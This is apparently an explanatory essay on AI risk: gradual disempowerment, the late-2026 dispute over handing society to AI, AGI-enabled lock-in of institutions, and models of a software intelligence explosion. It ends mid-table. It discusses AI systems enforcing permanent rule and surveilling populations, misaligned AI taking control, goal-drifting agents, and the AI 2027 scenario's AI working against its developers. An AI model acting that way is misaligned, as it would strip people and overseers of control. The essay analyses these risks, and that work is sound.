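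The philosopher Adam Bales has raised the more basic question of whether people must lose power when AI gains it. They need not, since an AI that discovered a cure for a disease could do something nobody could do before, and the people who received the cure would be able to do more as well. If power is the ability to get outcomes despite opposition, people lose it only where AI systems pursue something different from what people want and prevail.

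In some matters, however, one side's gain has to be the other's loss. People and machines cannot both have the final say over how a country uses its land or what its laws are. The argument about gradual disempowerment is strongest for decisions like these. People could live longer, richer lives and still have less and less say over the future. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, but this is a value judgement, and someone who cares mainly about welfare could reasonably disagree.

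### Would people notice and turn back?

Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the early signs would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Educated people would argue over whether the aims of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

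Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose doing so, and by then "everyone" would mostly mean machines. In Critch's story, even the directors of the automated companies cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Competition law does not help, because it addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

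Noticing the problem early may not be enough either. A rule that requires human oversight slows the firms that obey it, and the more it slows them, the more a firm gains by evading it. Countries that adopt such rules may also fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless governments coordinate internationally.

Firms take decisions back from machines when automation loses them money. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly under human control, rely on customers, insurers and courts to punish unreliable systems. That protects against AI that makes expensive mistakes, but much less against AI that performs well while leaving people with no say, because customers have nothing to complain about.

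Voters and politicians, however, have begun to notice. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams. People still did most jobs and cast all the votes at the time, and under the theory, that is when resistance has the best chance.

To check whether gradual disempowerment is happening, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, the complexity of laws and whether elections still change policy. It would also help to record how often organisations take decisions back from AI and how difficult that is. If these reversals became rarer and harder every year, that would be evidence for the theory. Frequent, easy reversals would be evidence against it, even if automation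 were widespread.

Estimates of the overall danger are still personal judgements. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate, which is not based on a model of how quickly institutions hand over decisions.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

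In late 2026 the debate shifted from whether society might drift into machine control to whether some AI developers wanted to bring it about. Critics called this position "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regarded rule by a benevolent superintelligence as one of the better outcomes. One developer told Teslo that it was not his preferred future but was much better than everybody dying.

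Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who makes a more positive case. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it fully shared their values, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. His case is strongest if the AI really does share their values, because overruling an adviser that is wiser than you and wants what you want will usually make things worse. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI fully shared human values, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent.

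Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on 22 November, shortly after an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Wang wrote that AI was already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only practical know-how and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes. He thought everyone could have more agency in the future, but only if the industry left its "default path".

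The next day Wang added that the path was "not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted every lab to use most of its compute to serve customers instead of speeding up AI's self-improvement. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to do it, as Common Dreams reported. This is the main weakness in Wang's position, because if nobody can control a superintelligence of the kind he described, rejecting a handover means not building one, and he did not say where Meta would stop.

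On 25 November the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* said the alleged view was that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also cited an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

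Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

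He distinguished this from letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He thought limits might be needed where AI builds its own successors or where jobs disappear too quickly, and he wanted caution where AI does safety research that people may be unable to trust. People might also keep some activities for themselves because they enjoyed them. He added that rival companies sold similar products while repeating slogans about human control.

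Others doubted Amodei's sincerity or his idea of democracy. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi, however, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argued that a truly democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such AI at all.

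Amodei's reply clearly answers the charge that he wants AI to govern, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting that. In their account, the danger builds as AI takes over more of the specific tasks about which Amodei has mixed feelings. He wrote that no single party should decide on automation, and that governments, companies and consumers would each settle part of the question. Dividing the decision protects people from a tyrant, but the decision is also divided in Critch's story, where competing firms each make sensible choices that lead to a result none of them chose.

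Zvi argued that every alternative to a handover was worse, except not building superintelligence, and that most AI companies had no real plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a middle course, in which people use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep them from becoming dangerous. Zvi pointed out that this would work only if there were a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak did not know a good way to set or enforce one.

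## From 2022: how AI could make an institution and its aims last

The dispute over handing decisions to AI would matter less if people could always take those decisions back. Every past government has eventually ended or changed because its leaders died, enemies invaded, subjects revolted or new technology shifted power to others. In 2022 three researchers argued that AI could remove all these causes. They built on an older argument about dictatorships that had little to do with AI.

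### Why past regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan made the older argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, need not be short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but Hitler had no serious opponents at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and both were very secure while millions of their people starved. Reform came later, when conditions were better, from successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

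Succession was therefore the weak point, and the existence of freer countries made the problem worse. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would eventually fall far behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because, like any singleton, it would have no rivals and could stagnate safely.

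Caplan had already argued on the blog Econlib (2005) that the two main dangers were any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. He worried less about surveillance, because the later Soviet Union had kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worried more about brain scans and genetic tests that could keep secret doubters out of the ruling party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

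Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and rose to 25% if that number fell to one. He admitted that this was guesswork, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation.

The evidence on ageing is also mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most dictators lose power in other ways first. An immortal ruler still needs generals who stay loyal, and AI could supply that loyalty too. Finnveden and colleagues go through four causes of past instability:

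| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | Germany's defeat in 1945 | A world government leaves no foreign powers |
| Ageing and death | The successors of Stalin and Mao | AI systems do not age, and copies replace any that fail |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The ruling side is too far ahead for an invention to help its rivals |
| Coups and revolts | Soldiers who change sides | AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials |

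### Storing aims without loss

A society can keep changing after a lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues use the term, provided that it stays within a much narrower range of outcomes than was likely before. Their argument assumes that AGI exists, and it has three steps:

1. An institution can store a detailed record of its aims and lose nothing over time.
2. It can build AI systems that go on pursuing those aims.
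3. If most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution, it can prevent disruption for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These are claims about what would be feasible. Whether anybody would do it is a separate question.

Written records lose much of what their writers meant. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new medical technology, and readers disagree about what they would have said. An institution with AGI could store a mind instead of a text. Its founders could discuss difficult cases with an AI until it understood what they wanted, and people in later centuries could start up that AI and ask it. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, the founders could store copies of their own minds.

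Computers occasionally corrupt what they store, but copies can correct one another. Suppose each copy gets an item wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the institution goes with the majority of three copies. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies err together:

**3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%**

More copies help very quickly:

| Copies voting | Chance that the majority is wrong |
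|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |

Ordinary computers already make far fewer errors than this, and modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less copying. Longer calculations need more copying per step, but the amount grows slowly. A calculation of a billion steps needs only about one and a half times as much copying per step as one of a million steps.

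All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a shared flaw causes every copy to make the same mistake in one case in a thousand. Three copies then get about 0.13% of cases wrong, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1%. Keeping copies on different continents protects them from the same earthquake or meteor, but not from a mistake in the original or a false belief that every copy learned from the same source.

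### Keeping machines to the aims

The second step requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version, in which AI of roughly human ability would be enough and its values would only have to be close to the founders'. The methods could also be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban competing systems. If developers never solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so failure at this step would probably not bring back ordinary politics.

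Even a well-aligned system might change, because an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and error correction cannot filter out harmful lessons while keeping useful ones. The institution could protect the system's goals if they were stored in a separate file. But they may instead resemble human values, which seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience can alter. In that case, new experience might gradually shift the system's goals, which researchers call value drift.

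Experiments on current AI agents show the problem on a small scale. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents strayed from their instructions during tasks of more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent strayed more when the task was long, required it to adapt and put pressure on its goal. This was partly because agents increasingly continued patterns that had built up in the preceding text.

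Newer agents are better at resisting pressure to abandon their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managing a fictional hedge fund kept to their goal of maximising profit even when experimenters pushed them towards other goals. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already strayed from that goal, they often continued to stray from it. These experiments tested whether agents keep to instructions for a single task, not to values learned in training, so they are weak evidence about what would happen over centuries, though they are more relevant to the proposed remedies.

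The simplest remedy is to start up the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and ask for its judgement on important decisions. The institution could also make experienced systems work under supervisors that have seen less of the world, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. But a fresh copy cannot judge the present without learning some history, and a record written by systems that had drifted might mislead every copy that read it. A majority vote would not help, because the copies would share the flaw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each copy a different summary, with the arguments in a different order, and letting the copies debate which summaries are fair. This should catch many errors, though nobody has tried it over long periods. They also warn that such treatment could do serious harm if AI systems turn out to have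 interests of their own.

An institution will also face situations that its founders never imagined. Suppose they lock in democracy, with one vote for each person, and people later learn to copy minds. If every copy gets a vote, the richest candidate can pay for enough copies to form a majority, but if copies get no vote, millions of thinking beings may have no say. The stored AI could try to work out what the founders would have wanted, but the founders may never have had a view on the question, and copies of them might disagree.

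Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could then choose a safe option, even if it was not the best, and stop its systems from considering the question further. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change so that new questions rarely arose. This makes the second step more plausible, but would require an enormous sacrifice. It also means that the institutions most able to last are those most willing to stop examining such questions. An institution that kept investigating moral questions might change its aims for good reasons. If all institutions that did so eventually reached similar conclusions, as some theories of morality predict, only those that stopped investigating could lock in whatever values they liked.

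### Lasting a million years

An institution that lasts a million years has to survive a million yearly chances of failure. If the risk is the same every year, it has even odds of lasting that long when

**(1 − yearly risk)^1,000,000 = 0.5**

The yearly risk must therefore stay below about 7 in 10 million. A government with even odds of lasting a century has a yearly risk of about 7 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times that limit. Nobody could confirm from experience that an institution met this standard, because one that only just met it would fail on average about once in 1.4 million years.

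Natural disasters alone might end a human civilisation within a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of lasting a million years is 37%. AI systems would be much harder to wipe out. They do not catch diseases or depend on crops, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy through years of darkness after an asteroid strike. If there were copies of them all over the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the institution.

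Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested economic and military dominance, as a singleton would, which would protect it from attack. AI systems would do all its essential work, so workers could not hurt it by going on strike. The AI systems could also watch anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction, create a rival power or leave to settle space.

In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain. Using that much computing power to run an AI that watched one person day and night would have cost $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, which would bring the annual cost per person to roughly $300 to $15,000 after ten years. An institution might need far less surveillance, since most people are in no position to threaten it.

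Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt about this step is cybersecurity. A single attack might disable every part of a centralised system, whereas in a world of separate governments it would disable only some of the governments. Copies on other continents would not protect the system if they ran the same software, because they would share the same flaw.

They consider the first and third steps solid, but are less certain of the second because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability is feasible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate completely. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more, with alien civilisations as the most likely obstacle.

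### Founders who change their minds

People who gain power may not want to bind themselves forever, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals its founders could never change. But they argue that founders would not have to decide all at once. A government could first make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to become more secure, and wait centuries before choosing which values to preserve.

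In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government that secures ten years in power, uses them to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it has a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance of survival rises to 81%. The risk therefore does not have to start as low as 7 in 10 million, provided that it keeps falling.

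Leaders may also want stability for ordinary reasons. If AI speeds up invention, wars and shifts of power, a leader could live through centuries' worth of upheaval. Surveillance or strict control of weapons might look like the only way to survive it. Once a government has paid for these measures, extending them may be cheap. Medicine that lengthened lives would give leaders a selfish reason to plan further ahead.

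Even a small yearly chance of lock-in also adds up over long periods. At 0.1% a year, a society has a 63% chance of entering a permanent state within a thousand years and a 99% chance within five thousand. But the yearly chance could fall, because a society that feared permanent rule could keep making it harder to establish. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a society that made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something. This is true, but a lasting ban on permanent rule would leave a society far more possible futures than permanent rule would.

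Robin Hanson doubts that aims would stay fixed even if somebody wanted them to. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can last forever in principle, but it "consistently rots". These are good reasons not to assume that an immortal institution would keep its aims. But companies change partly because new people replace the old, so the comparison is weaker for an institution that can restart its original staff. Software often fails because everything around it changes, which would be a serious problem for an institution that allowed progress but less so for one that had stopped it.

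### Rivals who do not go away

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky considered causes of change similar to those in the 2022 paper. He found that technology seemed less likely to remove one of them, competition between societies, because a government with total control at home could still be attacked from outside. He saw several ways this competition might end. The first society with very advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up space and agree never to attack one another. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that nobody could take anyone else's territory.

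None of these is certain. Caplan thought that modern communications made it highly implausible for one country to keep a breakthrough in AI to itself long enough to rearrange world politics. If he was right, no country could achieve dominance alone, so Finnveden and colleagues' third step would need a broad agreement. Technology could make such an agreement easier to keep. MacAskill describes two countries that build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them, with each able to inspect the other's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country could bind itself alone, for example by making its retaliation automatic even if retaliating would hurt it. That might deter attacks, but the country could no longer reconsider before retaliating.

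Continued competition might not keep the future open either. Karnofsky imagines digital beings who copy themselves freely and compete for territory. The most ambitious and hardest-working might come to fill most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone had wanted. He therefore distinguishes between a world where governments make permanent what they choose, one where competition produces predictable winners, and one that stays unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately protected its diversity.

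### Weaker forms of persistence

Since 2025 MacAskill has put more emphasis on effects that last even if society keeps changing. *Persistent Path-Dependence* is about events that could easily have gone another way, and whose effects endure for much of civilisation's future and change how good that future should be on average. Persistent path-dependence includes lock-in, but also cases such as a world order that keeps changing but would have developed quite differently under another country's leadership.

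Some of MacAskill's mechanisms would need little force. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation, which he expects to be mostly AI. A dictator would not need secret police if all his subjects had been designed to approve of him. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never lose their faith or leave their party. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, and the rules for the first claims would shape who owns nearly everything.

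He also thinks the founders of the United States may already have had such an effect. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived, in modified form, for more than 250 years. If the United States now leads the development of superintelligence and builds the same ideas into institutions that AI enforces, the founders' choices could influence the very distant future.

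Social scientists had long used "lock-in" in a more ordinary sense. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how railways, software and institutions become hard to change because people have spent money on them, formed routines around them and coordinated with others who use them. The technology that becomes established need not be the best one. The paper predicts that early decisions about AI will have similar effects, and gives the example of content rules in China, which plausibly explain why some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests.

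AI could strengthen this process by repeating people's values back to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI and AI influences institutions. Each turn of the loop slows further change, and the population can settle on values that suit most or all of its groups badly. Values that a developer builds into its AI models also make subcultures less distinct, even when the simulated people have little influence on one another. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that the mechanism is possible but not how strong it is in any real society. Ordinary lock-in of this kind might last decades, which on MacAskill's account may be long enough for the people who benefit to build something more permanent.

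### What early choices could decide

Even a small chance of lock-in can dominate an argument about the distant future. This weakens a common objection to planning that far ahead, which is that the effects of any choice fade. If a reform loses half its remaining effect every century, its total influence equals about 144 years of full effect. A reform with a 1% chance of lasting a million years at full effect, and no effect otherwise, has an average influence of 10,000 years, or about 70 times as much. But the argument is fragile, because the answer depends on a small probability that nobody can measure.

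MacAskill expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. If he is right, much of what will ever be decided will be settled within a few generations. Events other than extinction would also have predictable effects on the very distant future, and helping to shape a constitution or the rules for settling space could matter as much as preventing a disaster.

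But an event can have lasting effects without anyone knowing whether it makes the future better or worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts his case that early events could have such effects, but objects that he gives no evidence that they predictably change the future's expected value. For example, a treaty that permanently divided space between two powers would rule out many futures, and somebody deciding whether to support it would need to know whether it ruled out more good ones or more bad ones. The objection is weaker for extreme cases, such as permanent rule by a sadistic dictator, which would very probably be worse than a world that could still vote him out.

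The methods that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve a democracy. An institution might resist coups, invasions and fraud while deliberately staying open to change through elections and moral argument. It might permanently protect basic rights or ban weapons that could end civilisation. Some stability of this kind may even be necessary, because a society with no limits on how it can change could become a permanent dictatorship.

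Much depends on what the machines preserve. MacAskill compares an AI that enforces a constitution to a court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant. The constitution they helped write protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war. A machine that enforced their compromises exactly could have preserved slavery. If it had enforced only the amendment procedure, later generations could have abolished slavery by vote, though the slave states might have blocked this for a long time.

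MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in. MacAskill hoped for a long period of safety in which civilisation could debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replied that any central power strong enough to protect such a debate, or to stop nations from competing, could itself lock in values. Caplan had similarly warned on Econlib in 2008 that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be helping to bring about totalitarianism.

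In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anybody noticed them. He preferred that a coalition of democracies, rather than any single actor, build superintelligence. This partly answers Hanson and Caplan, because members of a coalition can check one another, but only while each keeps enough independent power to refuse the others.

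## From 2023: AI that does AI research

The time democracies would have to form such a coalition depends on how quickly AI improves once it does much of its own research. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion didn't include a way to calculate its speed. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied explosive economic growth, published a model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

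If going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. But AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks can also do some of the research on chips and algorithms. This makes effective compute grow faster, which lets AI take over more of the research, so the transition takes less time. Davidson's central estimate for the transition was about three years.

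The 2023 model covered all the inputs to AI progress, including chip research and rising budgets, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) explains. Later work focused on software, where progress would probably be fastest because a company can install better software on all its chips at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

### The software feedback loop

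In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI improves it further, with compute held fixed. Software here includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools that surround a model. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which should make the loop faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the loop would weaken regulation that relies on tracking chips, because a company could develop dangerous AI without acquiring more chips.

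Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Suppose efficiency has just doubled, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If r is above 1, the extra work is less than double and the next doubling comes sooner. In the simplest version:

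**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)**

If the first doubling takes 100 days, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 2nd | 89 | 100 | 119 |
| 3rd | 79 | 100 | 141 |
| 5th | 63 | 100 | 200 |
| 10th | 35 | 100 | 476 |
| All ten together | 628 | 1,000 | 2,461 |

Forethought's version also accounts for duplicated work, which makes any speed-up or slowdown more gradual, but progress still accelerates only if r is above 1.

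To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. If efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every 12, r is 2. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running an equally good model halved every 3.6 months after November 2021, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

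This estimate could be too low, because it counts savings in compute but not abilities that earlier models lacked altogether. It could also be too high, because AI companies were buying far more compute for experiments over the same years. If that compute produced much of the progress, extra researchers alone would have produced less. Progress in other kinds of software has been mixed. In one analysis of algorithms for problems with very large datasets, nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved in several decades.

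### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's paper simulates what happens after a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking. It never pauses to check that the new systems are safe, and it gets no new chips. Three judgements drive the results:

| Judgement | Range | Main basis |
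|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves at first | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth in software efficiency and research effort, with adjustments |
| How much more efficient software can become | A million to ten quadrillion times | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |

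The surveys were small. Five researchers estimated that so much extra thinking would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it converts the average to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same people estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the corresponding figure was 28. The paper's median of 8 is lower than both figures.

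Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values and estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. In the simulation, progress would start from AI that already matched top human experts at AI research.

Because compute stays fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. At the median, software initially improves eight times as fast as before, which is enough unless progress soon slows. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on this initial speed-up. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve 20 times as fast on average, so the loop would usually have to keep accelerating for a long time.

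In the simulation, progress often can't keep accelerating, because r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress then slows, though it may remain much faster than today's.

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers. Its forecast lies between those of people who expect the loop to stop almost immediately and that of Bostrom, who in 2014 found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the loop could continue beyond roughly a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is only three or four doublings.

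### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and each test uses compute. Forethought's model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between thinking and compute. A lower elasticity would limit how much extra thinking could achieve, as it does when laboratories are scarce. With equal weights on the two inputs:

**research output = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

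The substitution parameter ρ is another way to express the elasticity, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Suppose ρ is −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, and both inputs start at 1. As thinking grows without limit, thinking^−0.2 shrinks to nothing. That leaves (½)^−5, which is 32, so research output can never exceed 32 times its starting level:

| Increase in thinking, with compute fixed | Increase in research output |
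|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 6 times |
| 900 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

A laboratory at this limit would do a year's research in about 11 days, so the bottleneck still allows a huge jump in speed, but it prevents continued acceleration. Close to the limit, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research very little, while each improvement is still harder to find than the last.

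The limit is also extremely sensitive to ρ. It is 1,024 if ρ is −0.1, but only 4 if ρ is −0.5. These values correspond to elasticities of 0.91 and 0.67, which economists would normally regard as fairly similar, yet the first leaves room for an intelligence explosion and the second hardly allows a speed-up.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI developers. When they measured compute as the amount available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means thinking can easily replace compute. It was close to zero when they accounted for the growing size of the best models, which limits how many experiments at that scale a developer can run. Four companies are too few to show which estimate is right.

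The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms effectively increase the compute available for experiments, because the same chips can run more of them. An AI workforce could also test its ideas on tiny models and run large tests only on the most promising ones. Researchers at Epoch AI reply that some important innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they help large models much more than small ones. A test on a tiny model may show no benefit, so the idea gets discarded. If most valuable ideas are like this, AI researchers need experiments near the size of the best existing models, and those get more expensive as the models grow.

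Training causes another delay. If each new model takes months to train, a workforce that thinks of improvements in days still has to wait months for a model that includes them. A company could use some of its gains to shorten training runs instead of improving its models. If its software became four times as efficient, it could halve the length of a run and still use twice as much effective compute as before. Forethought tested a version of its model that works this way and found that its broad conclusions held. But the delay would matter a great deal for any forecast of a transition within days.

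### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, described a feedback loop month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. Its first model for this purpose makes algorithms improve 50% faster. By March 2027 it has an AI that codes better than any person, and runs enough copies to equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research.

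By September, 300,000 copies of a better model each think roughly 50 times as fast as a person. The company gets through a year of work every week, and progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In the scenario, a shortage of compute for experiments keeps progress from being even faster.

Meanwhile, China has stolen an earlier model, so OpenBrain is afraid to slow down. When its staff find evidence that the newest AI is working against them, a small committee has to decide whether to slow down anyway. In one ending, the committee continues, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and has the AI rebuilt so that people can check its reasoning, which leaves the committee with enormous power.

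The scenario made many dated predictions, which is rare in this field. In August 2026 its authors judged that events had moved at 70–90% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and the start of 2028. This is an impressive record, although they were grading their own predictions. It also covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI takes over the research, so it is weak evidence of whether the later acceleration will happen.

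Kokotajlo and others from the scenario team also maintain a forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Three months after the model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, built a simpler model that draws on the same ideas. According to METR's list of research notes, it gives a date of about 2032 for a more demanding milestone, 99% automation of AI research.

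In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a laboratory's work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so Kokotajlo extrapolated the part above 1. He started from an uplift of 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and set 20 as the target. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

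**5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months**

Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028. The answer depends less on the starting point than on how fast uplift grows:

| Uplift at the start | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
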